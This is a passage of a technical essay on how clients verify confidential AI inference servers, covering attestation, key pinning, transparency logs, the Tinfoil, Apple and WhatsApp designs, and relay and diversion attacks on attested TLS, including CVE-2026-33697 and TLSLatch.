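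Palmer recommended certificate transparency instead. Public logs list the certificates that authorities issue, so a site's owner can check for unauthorized ones. Several people who replied to the proposal objected that a log reveals an attack only afterwards, and that hardly anyone would monitor it for a small site.

Most of the trouble with browser pinning arose because the owners of sites and browsers are strangers to each other. Here, the company and its supplier have a contract, and the company can send new pins to its laptops with a software update, so I see little reason for an agent program to avoid pins. The company would have to exempt the agent from any proxy that decrypts staff traffic, since the proxy presents its own key. Malware with enough rights on the laptop can still replace the stored pin.

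### Getting the hardware to vouch for a key

Like a certificate, a pin still matches if the model provider's staff change the software behind the key. Attestation ties the key to a measurement of the software. On the server, this takes four steps:

1. The host machine starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes what it loads, such as the firmware and kernel, to produce the launch measurement *M*.
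2. Software inside the virtual machine generates a key pair. The private key stays in memory that the host can't read.
3. The same software hashes the public key, *r* = H(*pk*), and asks the processor for evidence with *r* in the report data.
4. The processor signs *M*, *r*, its firmware version and the machine's security settings with its attestation key:

evidence = Sign(*sk*_AK, *M* || *r* || version || settings)

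The laptop receives this evidence with the manufacturer's certificates and makes five checks:

1. The signature verifies, and the certificates lead to a manufacturer's root key that the client already holds.
2. The processor's firmware has at least the minimum patch level, since older firmware may have known holes.
3. The debug flag is off. In debug mode, the host can read the virtual machine's memory.
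4. *M* equals the reference value for the provider's software.
5. The hash of the key on the TLS connection equals *r*.

If all five succeed, the agent pins the key and sends its prompt.

The processor signs whatever report data it receives, so a malicious program could insert the hash of a key that someone outside the machine controls. The client can rely on *r* only because *M* identifies a program that inserts the hash of a key it has just made. Someone must have read the program's code to confirm that it does this.

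Suppose the reference value is 7c1e and the minimum patch level is 22. The honest server's key hashes to a94f. An impostor has tricked an authority into issuing a certificate for the provider's name and has diverted the laptop's traffic to a machine whose key hashes to 3b08. The impostor can copy the honest server's evidence or run altered software on a genuine confidential virtual machine.

| What the laptop checks | Honest server | Impostor with copied evidence | Impostor with altered software |
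|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the provider's name | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Manufacturer's signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Patch level (at least 22) | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Debug flag | Off | Off | Off |
| Measurement (7c1e expected) | 7c1e | 7c1e | **e2d5** |
| Report data | a94f | a94f | 3b08 |
| Hash of the key on the connection | a94f | **3b08** | 3b08 |
| Result | Pin a94f and send the prompt | Refuse: the keys differ | Refuse: wrong software |

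Ordinary TLS would accept all three. If the impostor changes e2d5 to 7c1e, the manufacturer's signature no longer verifies. If the impostor presents the honest server's public key, the TLS setup fails because the impostor doesn't have the private key. The same two comparisons catch a provider's own employee who intercepts traffic at a load balancer or installs software that logs prompts. They catch a swapped model only if the measured software checks the hash of the model's weights when it loads them.

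An impostor could also rent a genuine machine and run the provider's published software unchanged. The laptop would then see 7c1e, with 3b08 in both of the last two rows, and every check would pass. The evidence shows which software holds the key but not whose machine it runs on, so the client still needs something that ties the machine to the provider's name.

### Pins on software and pins on keys

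A client can store the expected measurement, the expected connection key, or both. The measurement and key change at different times. If the server makes its key when it starts, they change as follows:

| Event | Measurement | Connection key | Client that stores only the key | Client that stores only the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server renews its certificate but keeps its key | Same | Same | Connects | Connects |
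| The server reboots | Same | New | Refuses | Checks the new evidence and connects |
| The provider updates the software | New | New | Refuses | Refuses until it has a new reference value |

A client that verifies the server's attestation doesn't need to store the connection key for long, because it can derive the pin again from new evidence whenever the key changes. If the server loses its key, it generates another and its hardware attests to the new key, so nobody needs a backup pin or has to wait 60 days for an old pin to expire.

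If the company accepts only the measurement 7c1e, its agents will still be locked out when the provider moves to a new software release. Tinfoil, which serves AI models from confidential virtual machines, documents several levels of strictness. A client can accept any release from a named code repository, only a particular version, only a file with a particular SHA-256 hash, or only a particular version and hash together. Naming just the repository avoids interruptions, but has the same weakness as automatically approving every update to the agent program. If it names a hash, the company must test each release and switch its agents over in time. According to Tinfoil's November 2026 documentation, the feature was in beta and only two Tinfoil client tools supported it.

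### Where the reference value comes from

The laptop now has to check whether 7c1e is the right measurement. It can't rely on the provider for the answer, because the provider is the party it is checking.

If the provider publishes its source code, an outsider can in principle compile it, compute the measurement and compare it with the one the server reports. This works only with a *reproducible build*, in which the same source always produces the same file. Ordinary builds often include timestamps or details of the machine that compiled them, so two builds of the same source have different hashes. Even with a reproducible build, a laptop can't recompile a server's whole software stack before each prompt.

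A transparency log lets a few people do this work for everyone. It is a public record to which entries can only be added, and the client accepts a measurement only if it appears there. Many logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the last hash, or root, is

*R* = H(H(*a* || *b*) || H(*c* || *d*))

To show that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *d* and H(*a* || *b*). The client recomputes *R* and compares it with the log's signed root. With a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. Nobody can change or delete an entry without changing the root, and anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change.

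The public log makes it harder for the provider to target one customer. If the provider wanted to read this company's prompts, it could build a version of the server software that copies them, but the laptop would refuse that version unless its measurement was in the log. The provider could still log the bad version, and it might go unnoticed if nobody checked.

### Tinfoil's design

Tinfoil uses GitHub's build service to compile its software and records the resulting measurements in Sigstore, a public log that the Linux Foundation manages. The log entry shows which file GitHub built, but not that the file matches the published source. Tinfoil therefore makes its virtual machine image reproducible so that auditors can rebuild it. Servan-Schreiber and Berra (2025) acknowledge in *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil* that customers still rely on GitHub to compile the code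 correctly and on the manufacturer to make correct chips.

When a Tinfoil server starts, it generates one key pair for TLS and another for encrypting individual messages. It requests evidence from the processor that covers both public keys. Then it gets a normal web certificate for an address under tinfoil.sh, with a hash of the evidence among the certificate's names. The certificate ties the machine to Tinfoil's domain, so an outsider who runs the same software elsewhere can't easily pose as Tinfoil. The certificate also goes into the public certificate logs, so every start-up leaves a record. An auditor could use those records to look for tampering later, but Tinfoil doesn't offer a supported tool for this.

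If the company's agent used Tinfoil, the client library on the laptop would do the following on each connection, Tinfoil explains:

1. Fetch the server's evidence and verify it.
2. Fetch the Sigstore record for the software release and verify that too.
3. Compare the measurement in the evidence with the one in the record.
4. Open a TLS connection and check that the server's key matches the key in the evidence.

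The library may fetch these files through Tinfoil's own caches. The signature checks run on the laptop, so a malicious cache can block the connection but can't make the library accept false evidence.

The laptop connects to a router, which reads each request, forwards it to a machine running the chosen model and records usage for billing. Because the router can read the prompts, it runs in its own confidential virtual machine, which the laptop checks. The router checks each model server before forwarding anything to it, and encrypts the traffic to the key in that server's evidence. The router's measured software specifies the trusted code repository for each model, so Tinfoil can't switch a model to a different repository without publishing a new router. The weights are also tied to the log. The laptop therefore relies on the router's code to protect the connection to the model server, but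 it has checked which code the router runs.

#### When the agent runs in a browser

The fourth step fails if the employee uses the agent through a web page. Tinfoil's *Verification Types* explains that browsers give JavaScript no way to inspect the TLS connection. The page's code can fetch the evidence and find that the report data is a94f, but it can't check whether the browser's connection uses a94f or 3b08.

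Tinfoil's *Encrypted HTTP Body Protocol* gets around this by encrypting the message a second time. The page takes the server's message key from the evidence and encrypts the body of each request to it. An interceptor who controls the TLS connection can't read the body, but can read the headers, which the network needs for routing. The protocol also works through proxies. The encrypted body stops an interceptor from substituting a different key for the reply. A request without a body, such as a plain page fetch, therefore can't have an encrypted response, so a developer who wants a private reply has to send at least a small body.

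Servan-Schreiber and Berra reduced Tinfoil's browser verifier from about 80 megabytes, which sometimes delayed a page by more than 15 seconds, to under 50 kilobytes. A harder problem is that the web server also supplies the JavaScript that does the checking, so a compromised server could send one chosen user a page that skips verification and displays a passing result. To prevent this, they plan to use WEBCAT, a browser extension from the Freedom of the Press Foundation that compares a page's code with a signed list before running it. If the company installs the agent program itself, the program doesn't have to fetch its verifier from the server at every visit, but the company then has to manage the program's updates.

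### Apple and WhatsApp

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a device that encrypts each request for a small set of servers before sending it. Before encrypting the request's key to a server's public key, the device checks the server's certificate and confirms that the server's measurement appears in a public log. The load balancers that pass the request along can't read it.

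Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could use AI features such as message summaries without showing Meta their messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a server that makes a new key pair for every connection. The phone sends a nonce when it opens the connection. Software in the virtual machine bundles the nonce with the log's signatures, and places hashes of the bundle and the new public key in the report data. It then signs its own certificate and attaches the evidence. No certificate authority vouches for this key, so the phone relies on the hardware's signature and the log. The app has AMD's root key, minimum firmware versions and the log's public key built in.

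| | Tinfoil | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | AMD or Intel, with NVIDIA graphics processors | Apple's own, and since 2026 also Intel and NVIDIA | AMD, with NVIDIA graphics processors |
| What the client encrypts to | Keys that the server makes at start-up | Keys of a small set of checked servers | A new key for each connection |
| Log | Sigstore | An append-only log that Apple publishes | A list that Cloudflare keeps and signs, without a Merkle tree |
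| What outsiders can inspect | Source code and a reproducible image | Program files and some of the source | Program files, but not models or system prompts |

Both Apple and Meta try to prevent an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised server. Requests reach the data centre through an outside company's relay, which hides the sender's internet address. They carry credentials that prove the sender may use the service without identifying them. In Apple's design, the load balancer chooses the set of servers without knowing whose request it is handling. If it effectively picked 10 of 1,000 servers at random and an attacker controlled one of the 1,000, that server could read about 1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose which. WhatsApp features that connect directly to the chosen server can reveal the phone's address. When that happens, Meta relies on random selection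 and limits on retries.

The purchasing agent needs an account so that the provider can bill the company. A provider that knows who is calling can send that customer's prompts to particular machines, unless it separates billing from routing in a similar way.

*PCC* (2024), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, praised Apple's design but pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the servers, so customers can't treat the manufacturer's signature as an independent check on the operator. In June 2026, Apple began running some requests on Google's servers, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for components there that could leak user data. This partly answers the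 criticism for the Google machines, but Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

Publishing attested code doesn't remove its bugs either. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute, in which a crafted file name reaches outside the intended folder. The researcher who found it received $150,000. A server with such a flaw would still produce a correct measurement, because the flaw is in the approved software.

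### What reviewers found in WhatsApp's system

Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing Private Processing before its launch. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. In 2026, the firm explained four of them in its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, and each corresponds to a check that seems straightforward in the worked example.

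The server read some settings after the processor had taken the measurement. One of those settings, LD_PRELOAD, tells Linux to load an extra library into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied messages, and phones would still have received the expected measurement. Meta now blocks the dangerous settings and restricts the characters that settings can contain.

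The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the host supplies to tell an operating system what hardware it has. A hostile host could have described a fake device with permission to read protected memory, and the virtual machine would have given it access. Meta replaced the boot loader with one that verifies the tables, so that tampering changes the measurement.

WhatsApp's client checked the firmware's patch level, but it originally took the number from the evidence, which the firmware fills in, so compromised firmware at level 19 could have reported 23. AMD's processors derive the attestation key from both a secret in the chip and the firmware versions, and AMD's certificate for that key lists those versions. The client now reads the patch level from the certificate, which old firmware can't alter.

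The evidence also contained nothing from the client to show that it was new. An attacker who once stole a virtual machine's TLS keys could have used them with the matching evidence to run a fake server indefinitely. In the worked example, the attacker would hold the private key behind a94f, so all five checks would succeed. Meta added a random value from the phone's side of the TLS setup to every piece of evidence. Trail of Bits recommends tying evidence to the whole setup exchange, which links it more strongly to the connection.

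Tinfoil's server requests its evidence at start-up, before any client can send a nonce. A client can tell that the server holds the private key now, but has to assume that the key hasn't leaked since the server started. Tinfoil's beta version adds a separate check that the statements about its code and platform are fresh, with a default limit of seven days.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from the implementation rather than from TEEs themselves, and warned that other deployments are likely to repeat them. Outsiders also had difficulty reproducing the virtual machine images, so they could not fully confirm what a measurement represented.

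### Parts that the measurement leaves out

A service can present valid evidence for one machine while other machines or programs handle the same prompt. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, found this in the encrypted mode of Venice, a company that sells access to AI models. Bednar also wrote a program that lets existing tools use that mode. It encrypts prompts to an attested key, but the machine holding that key is a gateway, which decrypts the prompts and sends them through a router to the machine with the graphics processor.

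The gateway's evidence did not rule out several problems. The gateway compiled its code at start-up, partly from stored files, so the measurement did not identify the exact program that ran. The evidence also would not have shown whether someone had installed a key for remote administrator access. The approved settings allowed public debug logs that could contain pieces of failed requests. The gateway checked the next machine's evidence but did not necessarily stop if the check failed. The measured claims did not cover the model's weights or the software that served the model, so Venice's customers could not have used the evidence to detect a swapped model. Bednar still considers the evidence much better than a bare promise not to keep logs, but narrower than the phrase "private inference" suggests.

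Venice's encrypted mode is also hard for agents to use because it can't carry tool calls, the structured messages a model sends to have the agent program do something, such as query the supplier's stock. Bednar's software has to guess the call from the model's ordinary text, and a coding agent that used it broke down after a few exchanges.

WhatsApp's servers load the model weights after start-up and compare them with hashes in the log, so Meta can't substitute a different model without adding an entry. An outside researcher can see that the model changed in a given week, but can't tell whether the new one is worse or behaves differently, because Meta keeps the models and system prompts private.

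Web searches leave the protected machine. If a WhatsApp user asks about something recent, the model writes a search query, and the server sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems and then to a search company. Meta removes the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows at most five per prompt. Users can see the queries or turn searching off. For the purchasing agent, a 100-character query could still contain a part number, a quantity and a target price.

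## Can an attacker pass off another machine's attestation as its own?

Suppose malware takes over the employee's laptop. The TPM has recorded the altered software, so the laptop's own quote would fail, and the malware can't forge a better one. But it can borrow one. The attacker keeps a second laptop with a genuine TPM and the approved software, and gets through the supplier's check like this:

1. The supplier's server sends a nonce to the infected laptop.
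2. The malware forwards the nonce to the clean laptop.
3. The clean laptop's TPM signs the nonce together with its own healthy register values.
4. The malware hands this quote to the supplier.
5. The verifier finds a genuine chip, the right nonce and approved measurements, so the supplier takes an order from the infected laptop.

The security researcher Bryan Parno described this trick in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The quote is accurate, but it describes a different laptop. The nonce shows that some TPM signed the quote just now, but it doesn't identify the machine that TPM is in.

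A verifier can stop the attack if it already has a record of which attestation key belongs to the employee's laptop. The company's own verifier has this record from enrolment, so it would reject a valid signature from another machine's key. A supplier that accepts any genuine TPM has no recorded key to check against. Enrolment has to happen before the malware arrives, because malware already on the laptop can enrol the clean machine's TPM instead.

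The attacker might also use a quote from a colleague's laptop, which the company has also enrolled. The supplier can catch this by requiring the order to be signed with a key in the same TPM that produced the quote. The infected laptop can't produce that signature, and the approved agent on the colleague's laptop signs only its own orders.

Sasaki and colleagues consider the same attack on an application that calls code inside a TEE. The compromised application forwards the attestation request to another machine with the expected software. They set separate requirements for replayed evidence and for relayed evidence, which can still be fresh.

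### Relay and diversion attacks on a server

The laptop faces the same problem when it checks the model provider's server. In a *relay attack*, the attacker presents the genuine server's evidence as its own. If the evidence contains only a nonce, the messages go as follows:

1. The laptop sends a nonce, and the attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens its own connection to the genuine server and sends the same nonce.
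3. The genuine server returns evidence that contains the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the laptop over their separate connection.
5. The laptop accepts the evidence and sends its prompt, encrypted to the attacker.
6. The attacker reads the prompt, forwards it to the genuine server and returns the real answer, so the employee notices nothing.

In a *diversion attack*, the attacker steers the laptop to a different machine that passes attestation honestly:

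1. The attacker redirects the laptop's traffic to a machine that runs the provider's approved software on a genuine processor, but stands in the attacker's own building.
2. That machine answers the nonce with its own evidence.
3. The laptop finds nothing wrong and sends its prompt.
4. The attacker uses physical access to the machine to read the prompt.

If the attacker can't break into the machine that receives the diverted prompt, the approved software protects the prompt there as it would at the provider. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation a machine belongs to, therefore treats diversion as a threat only where the attacker can physically attack the hardware. But one compromised machine anywhere in the world could endanger every customer whose traffic the attacker can redirect.

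Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, cover both attacks with one definition. The attacker wins if the client accepts the endpoint, sends a secret request, and the attacker recovers it. They give two sets of resources that are enough to win:

*T* and *R* ⇒ success

*T* and *B* ⇒ success

Here *T* is whatever the client requires as proof of the server's name, such as the private key behind a certificate. *R* is access to a running protected machine that the client's policy accepts. *B* is a copy of the secret that the genuine server's evidence attests to, which lets the attacker use ordinary equipment. Some designs use the same key for the server's certificate and its attestation. An attacker who steals that key gets both *T* and *B*, so the attestation no longer adds a barrier.

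### Before, during or after the handshake

How well a client can detect a relay depends on when the server's hardware signs the evidence. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, sets up a connection with an exchange called the handshake:

1. The laptop picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*^*x* in a message called ClientHello.
2. The server picks a secret number *y* and replies with *g*^*y* in its ServerHello. Both ends can now compute the shared secret *g*^*xy*.
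3. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the exchange so far, and a Finished message that confirms the keys.
4. The laptop sends its own Finished message, and then the prompt.

An eavesdropper sees *g*^*x* and *g*^*y* but has no practical way to compute *g*^*xy*. The certificate's private key is used only for signing, so someone who steals it can pose as the server on a new connection but can't use it to decrypt a connection between a client and the real server.

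This example uses small numbers to show what happens when an attacker sits between the laptop and the server. We set *g* to 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The laptop picks 6, the server picks 15 and the attacker picks 13.

| | Laptop sends | Laptop receives | Laptop's secret | Server's secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | 8 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker in the middle | 8 | 21 | 18 | 7 |

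The attacker can compute both 18 and 7, so it can read both connections. But the secrets at the two ends no longer match, and good evidence should expose the mismatch.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) compares three places to put the attestation evidence. All three require changes to the software that runs on top of TLS.

| When the hardware signs | What else has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
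|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Deployment, because a certificate authority or similar body takes part | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | The TLS protocol itself | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | Nothing | None |

Tinfoil's servers request evidence when they start, so they belong in the top row. The lack of recorded attacks in the bottom row is weaker evidence of security than it looks. At a standards meeting in November 2025, Sardar said the formal results so far covered only the first two approaches.

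### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) uses ProVerif, an automated tool for analysing security protocols, to study evidence sent during the handshake. The researcher describes the messages and the attacker's powers in a formal language. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable by default, gives the attacker control of the network, and looks for either an attack or a proof that none exists in that model.

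They asked whether the two ends of a connection must hold the same secret whenever they share the same evidence. In symbols, for any evidence *ev* and secrets *k* and *k*′:

Client(*ev*, *k*) and Server(*ev*, *k*′) ⇒ *k* = *k*′

The relay in the example breaks this rule, because the laptop accepts the evidence with secret 18 and the server produced it with secret 7. The rule comes in three strengths, depending on which secret *k* stands for:

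- **Level 1:** the shared secret *g*^*xy*.
- **Level 2:** the client's handshake key, which TLS derives from the shared secret and the full ClientHello and ServerHello.
- **Level 3:** the client's application key, which TLS derives from everything up to the server's Finished message.

Each level implies the ones below it. The purchasing agent needs Level 3, because the application key encrypts the prompt and the handshake key encrypts only the laptop's Finished message.

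The seven candidates differ in what the server puts in the report data. One ingredient, the early exporter, is a value that both ends compute from the ClientHello. The results below come from a July draft, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)* (Sardar, 2026). The list of users comes from its much longer September successor, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

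| Report data | Known users | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random value from the client's TLS handshake | None listed in September | None |
| 2. Separate nonce for attestation | None listed | None |
| 3. Early exporter | None listed | 1 |
| 4. Server's public key | None listed | None |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | 1 |
| 6. Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification | None |
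| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Revision 06 of a proposed TLS standard | 1 |

Sardar concludes that relay attacks work against all seven. A repair that changes the server's signature message reaches level 2. Level 3 may be impossible during the handshake because the application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the one that carries the evidence. The server would need to know the key before it could write that evidence.

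#### With and without a stolen key

The table hides a large difference in what the attacker needs. If the report data holds only a nonce, the attacker just forwards it, as in the relay described earlier, and steals nothing from the genuine server. If the report data also covers the server's public key, the same relay fails, because the attacker can't sign the handshake with the matching private key. To succeed, it has to steal that key first:

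1. The laptop sends its ClientHello and nonce to the attacker.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine server and receives fresh evidence for the server's public key.
3. The attacker picks its own secret number for the handshake with the laptop.
4. It presents the genuine evidence and signs the handshake with the stolen private key.
5. The laptop sees the right nonce and the right key, and sends its prompt to the attacker.

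The "None" beside Cocos AI and Contrast therefore means that their evidence gives no further protection once the private key leaks. It doesn't mean that anybody on the network can relay that evidence.

The key could leak without anyone breaking the processor. The software might have a bug, or an operator might have generated the key elsewhere and copied it into the virtual machine. Sardar and colleagues' September draft adds poor randomness, which could let an attacker predict the key instead of stealing it. As an example, they cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though they don't claim that it broke any attested connection. The processor would still sign evidence for a key compromised in any of these ways.

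An attacker who can extract a key from the protected machine's memory can perhaps extract the prompts too, in which case the relay seems to add little. The relay matters more when the attacker has only brief access to the memory, because it can then read later prompts from anywhere for as long as the genuine server keeps using the stolen key.

Nathanael Ritz extended the researchers' earlier published models to cover the flaw in Cocos AI. Ritz found that tying evidence to the key alone also fails with a newer key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. This supports the researchers' result, but Ritz built on their code and notes that the Cocos AI model inherits a limitation in how that code represents the original key exchange.

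### What a pinned key still protects

The purchasing agent's five checks on the model provider correspond to the fourth candidate, the public key alone. They stop a relay attack only if the attacker doesn't have the server's private key.

A nonce only prevents the attacker from using old evidence after the genuine server has discarded the key. Until then, the genuine server will answer the attacker's request for fresh evidence like anyone else's. The lifetime of the key therefore limits the damage. Cocos AI's affected versions made a new key for every connection, as Meta's server does, so a thief would have to extract the key while the connection was being set up. A key that a server makes at start-up is useful to a thief until the next restart.

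Diversion calls for a different precaution, which is to store the key from an earlier connection to the intended machine. The client will then refuse a diverted machine because its key is different. A client that works out a new pin from new evidence on each connection will accept a diverted machine that runs the approved software. In the table, the attacker has already got past the ordinary certificate check.

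| What the client requires | Relay without a stolen key | Relay with the server's private key | Diversion to an approved machine that the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that covers a nonce | Works | Works | Works |
| Evidence that covers the connection's public key | Fails | Works | Works |
| The same, and the key matches a stored pin | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Evidence that covers a secret of the current connection | Fails | Fails | Works |

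Gu and colleagues recommend using separate keys for the server's name and for its attestation, so that stealing one key doesn't defeat both checks. The provider can keep its certificate key for months and let the protected machine replace the attested key often.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the advisories around it

The researchers reported the stolen-key relay to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it on 14 December. They told the IETF on 11 January 2026. The developers of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, publicly described the problem on 27 February and issued a security advisory on 23 March. The flaw was added to the CVE catalogue on 26 March as CVE-2026-33697.

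According to the US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. The attacker must first extract the private TLS key, for example through physical access or a side channel (a leak through timing or other indirect signs). No patch existed at publication. Up-to-date firmware, stricter attestation policies and certificates on both sides reduced the risk but didn't remove it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and classifies the attack as complex and requiring local access.

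By mid-September the researchers' draft listed 12 published GitHub advisories on attestation during the handshake: seven from Privasys, three from Cocos AI and two from Edgeless Systems. The draft also lists two CVEs, but both cover the same Cocos AI flaw, and one is the European Union's record of it. Not all 12 advisories describe relays. The most severe, for Contrast, concerns policies that can miss a substituted software image. One from Privasys concerns diversion, and another concerns a gap between when something is checked and when it is used.

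| Product or proposal | Position in September 2026, according to the researchers' draft unless stated |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Version 0.9.0 sends evidence after the handshake, according to the company |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Published a relay advisory in July, but still vulnerable |
| Meta's Private Processing | Updated specification still vulnerable, with no published advisory listed |
| Privasys | Archived the old method in two TLS libraries and moved to evidence after the handshake |
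| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived in July |
| TLS attestation draft, revision 10 | Withdrawn by its authors in July |
| Early-attestation draft, revision 06 | Still vulnerable |
| FACTS draft by Ritz, revision 00 | Still vulnerable |

For Meta, "vulnerable" assumes the attacker has stolen the key. The updated design covers the server's public key, so a relay would require the private key for that particular connection.

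Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 score with those of known hardware attacks on TEEs, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because an attacker may need that kind of hardware attack to get the key. The lower-scored attack would then be part of the higher-scored one.

### Cocos AI's reply and redesign

The company's February response, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, accepts the finding and sets out the old design in detail. The client put a 64-byte nonce in a TLS field meant for the server's hostname. The server generated a key pair, hashed the public key together with the nonce, and asked the processor for evidence with that hash in the report data:

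*r* = SHA3-512(*pk* || *n*)

It then embedded the evidence in a certificate, which it could sign itself. The client switched off the normal certificate checks and used its own code to check the evidence. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that a bug in that code could have left the connection with no check.

They argue that the design was secure as long as the private key stayed inside the TEE, and that using new keys for each connection limited the opportunity for theft. But they agree that a system shouldn't depend on that one assumption. They also repeat an early summary of the analysis in which no candidate reached even level 1. The July results are slightly better, with the three candidates that use the early exporter reaching level 1.

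Version 0.9.0, which Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe, finishes the TLS handshake first. The client then sends a nonce *n* over the encrypted connection. Both ends feed it into a TLS exporter, a standard function that derives extra values from the secrets of one connection. The server asks for evidence that covers

*r* = H(*pk* || Exporter(label, *n*))

In the example with small numbers, the laptop computes the exporter value from a shared secret of 18, while the genuine server computes it from 7. The two values of *r* therefore differ, and the laptop rejects the relayed evidence even if the attacker has the server's private key. The attacker knows the laptop's exporter value but can't get the server's evidence for it, because the approved server software only requests evidence for its own connection.

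Oina and Miladinovic claim level 2 for this design, without a formal proof. The design may be stronger than they claim, because TLS 1.3 derives both ordinary exporter values and the application key from the handshake messages up to the server's Finished message.

In August, Cocos AI published two further advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. One concerned evidence tied to the wrong session in its checks for Intel processors. The other concerned a client for AMD processors that could accept evidence with empty report data, and choosing *r* carefully doesn't help if the client doesn't compare it.

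### The argument for waiting until the handshake is over

Cocos AI based its redesign on a proposed standard, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Fossati, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). An exported authenticator is an existing TLS mechanism that lets one end of an open connection prove that it holds a further certificate. The draft adds attestation evidence to that proof and works with both the background-check and passport models. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* explains that a value exported from the session shows that the evidence came from the machine at the other end and not from a copy. The handshake stays ordinary, so clients that don't support attestation can still connect.

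Sardar and colleagues also argue that the server's state can change after the handshake, so a client that stays connected for hours needs new evidence from time to time. If the software must support evidence after the handshake anyway, they see no reason to build a second method for providing it during the handshake. A client that needs only one check can make it immediately after connecting.

The opposing early-attestation draft, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), keeps evidence in the handshake, but changes the value that ties it to the connection and adds later checks for long sessions. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value contains no shared secret, so it can't prevent a relay. The later checks might prevent one, but then the evidence in the handshake seems unnecessary. Ritz has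 been analysing the new value separately.

The two sides of the dispute overlap more than the papers' tone suggests. Fossati, Sheffer, Mihalcea and Reddy have worked on both drafts, and Sardar is a co-author of the one that uses exported authenticators. Reddy (2026) also acknowledged in March that an attacker may be able to substitute a key or relay evidence when a client checks the evidence and the TLS key separately, and proposed another draft to tie the evidence to the key.

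One practical advantage of putting evidence in the handshake is that the client can refuse the connection before it opens. If the evidence comes afterwards, the connection is already usable while the check is still running. According to the November 2025 minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* group, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent an application from using the session before attestation has succeeded. A careless agent program could send its price list before the check finishes, and no choice of report data can undo that.

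### Holding the prompt back

Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to close this gap without changing the application or its TLS library. On the server, a small program inside the confidential virtual machine watches for the ServerHello and notes the server's public value *Y* = *g*^*y*. It confirms that *Y* belongs to an active connection on the same machine, and requests evidence that covers

*b* = H(server, group, *Y*)

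where "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the exchange. On the laptop, another program lets the ClientHello through and then holds everything else that the laptop tries to send, including its Finished message. It computes *b* from the ServerHello that the laptop actually received. If the evidence matches, the program releases the held data and steps out of the way. If not, it drops the data.

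In the example with small numbers, an attacker who sends its own value, 21, fails because the evidence covers 19. If the attacker forwards 19, the comparison succeeds, but the attacker doesn't know the server's secret number, 15, so it can't compute the shared secret. A stolen certificate key doesn't help in either case. Gu and colleagues prove that an attacker with only that key has almost no better chance of recovering a random *ℓ*-bit secret than by guessing, which succeeds with probability 2^−*ℓ*.

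Unlike the solution from Sardar and colleagues, TLSLatch puts no shared secret into the evidence, since *Y* is public. It relies on attested software to report correctly that the protected machine generated *Y*, so the proof assumes that the watching program, the kernel and the TLS library all work correctly. The proof also assumes that the attacker has no accepted machine that leaks requests, so diversion to a physically compromised server remains an open problem.

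TLSLatch adds little delay. For a 1-kilobyte request, it added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds on Linux, Windows and macOS. For 64 megabytes, it added at most 4.6% to the total time, because it does nothing after the first check. It reduces the server's capacity much more. The test processor, a Hygon chip, needed about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each piece of evidence, which allows at most about 300 new connections per second if it produces one piece at a time. With 64 requests in progress at once, TLSLatch handled 271 per second, compared with roughly 3,100 for ordinary TLS.

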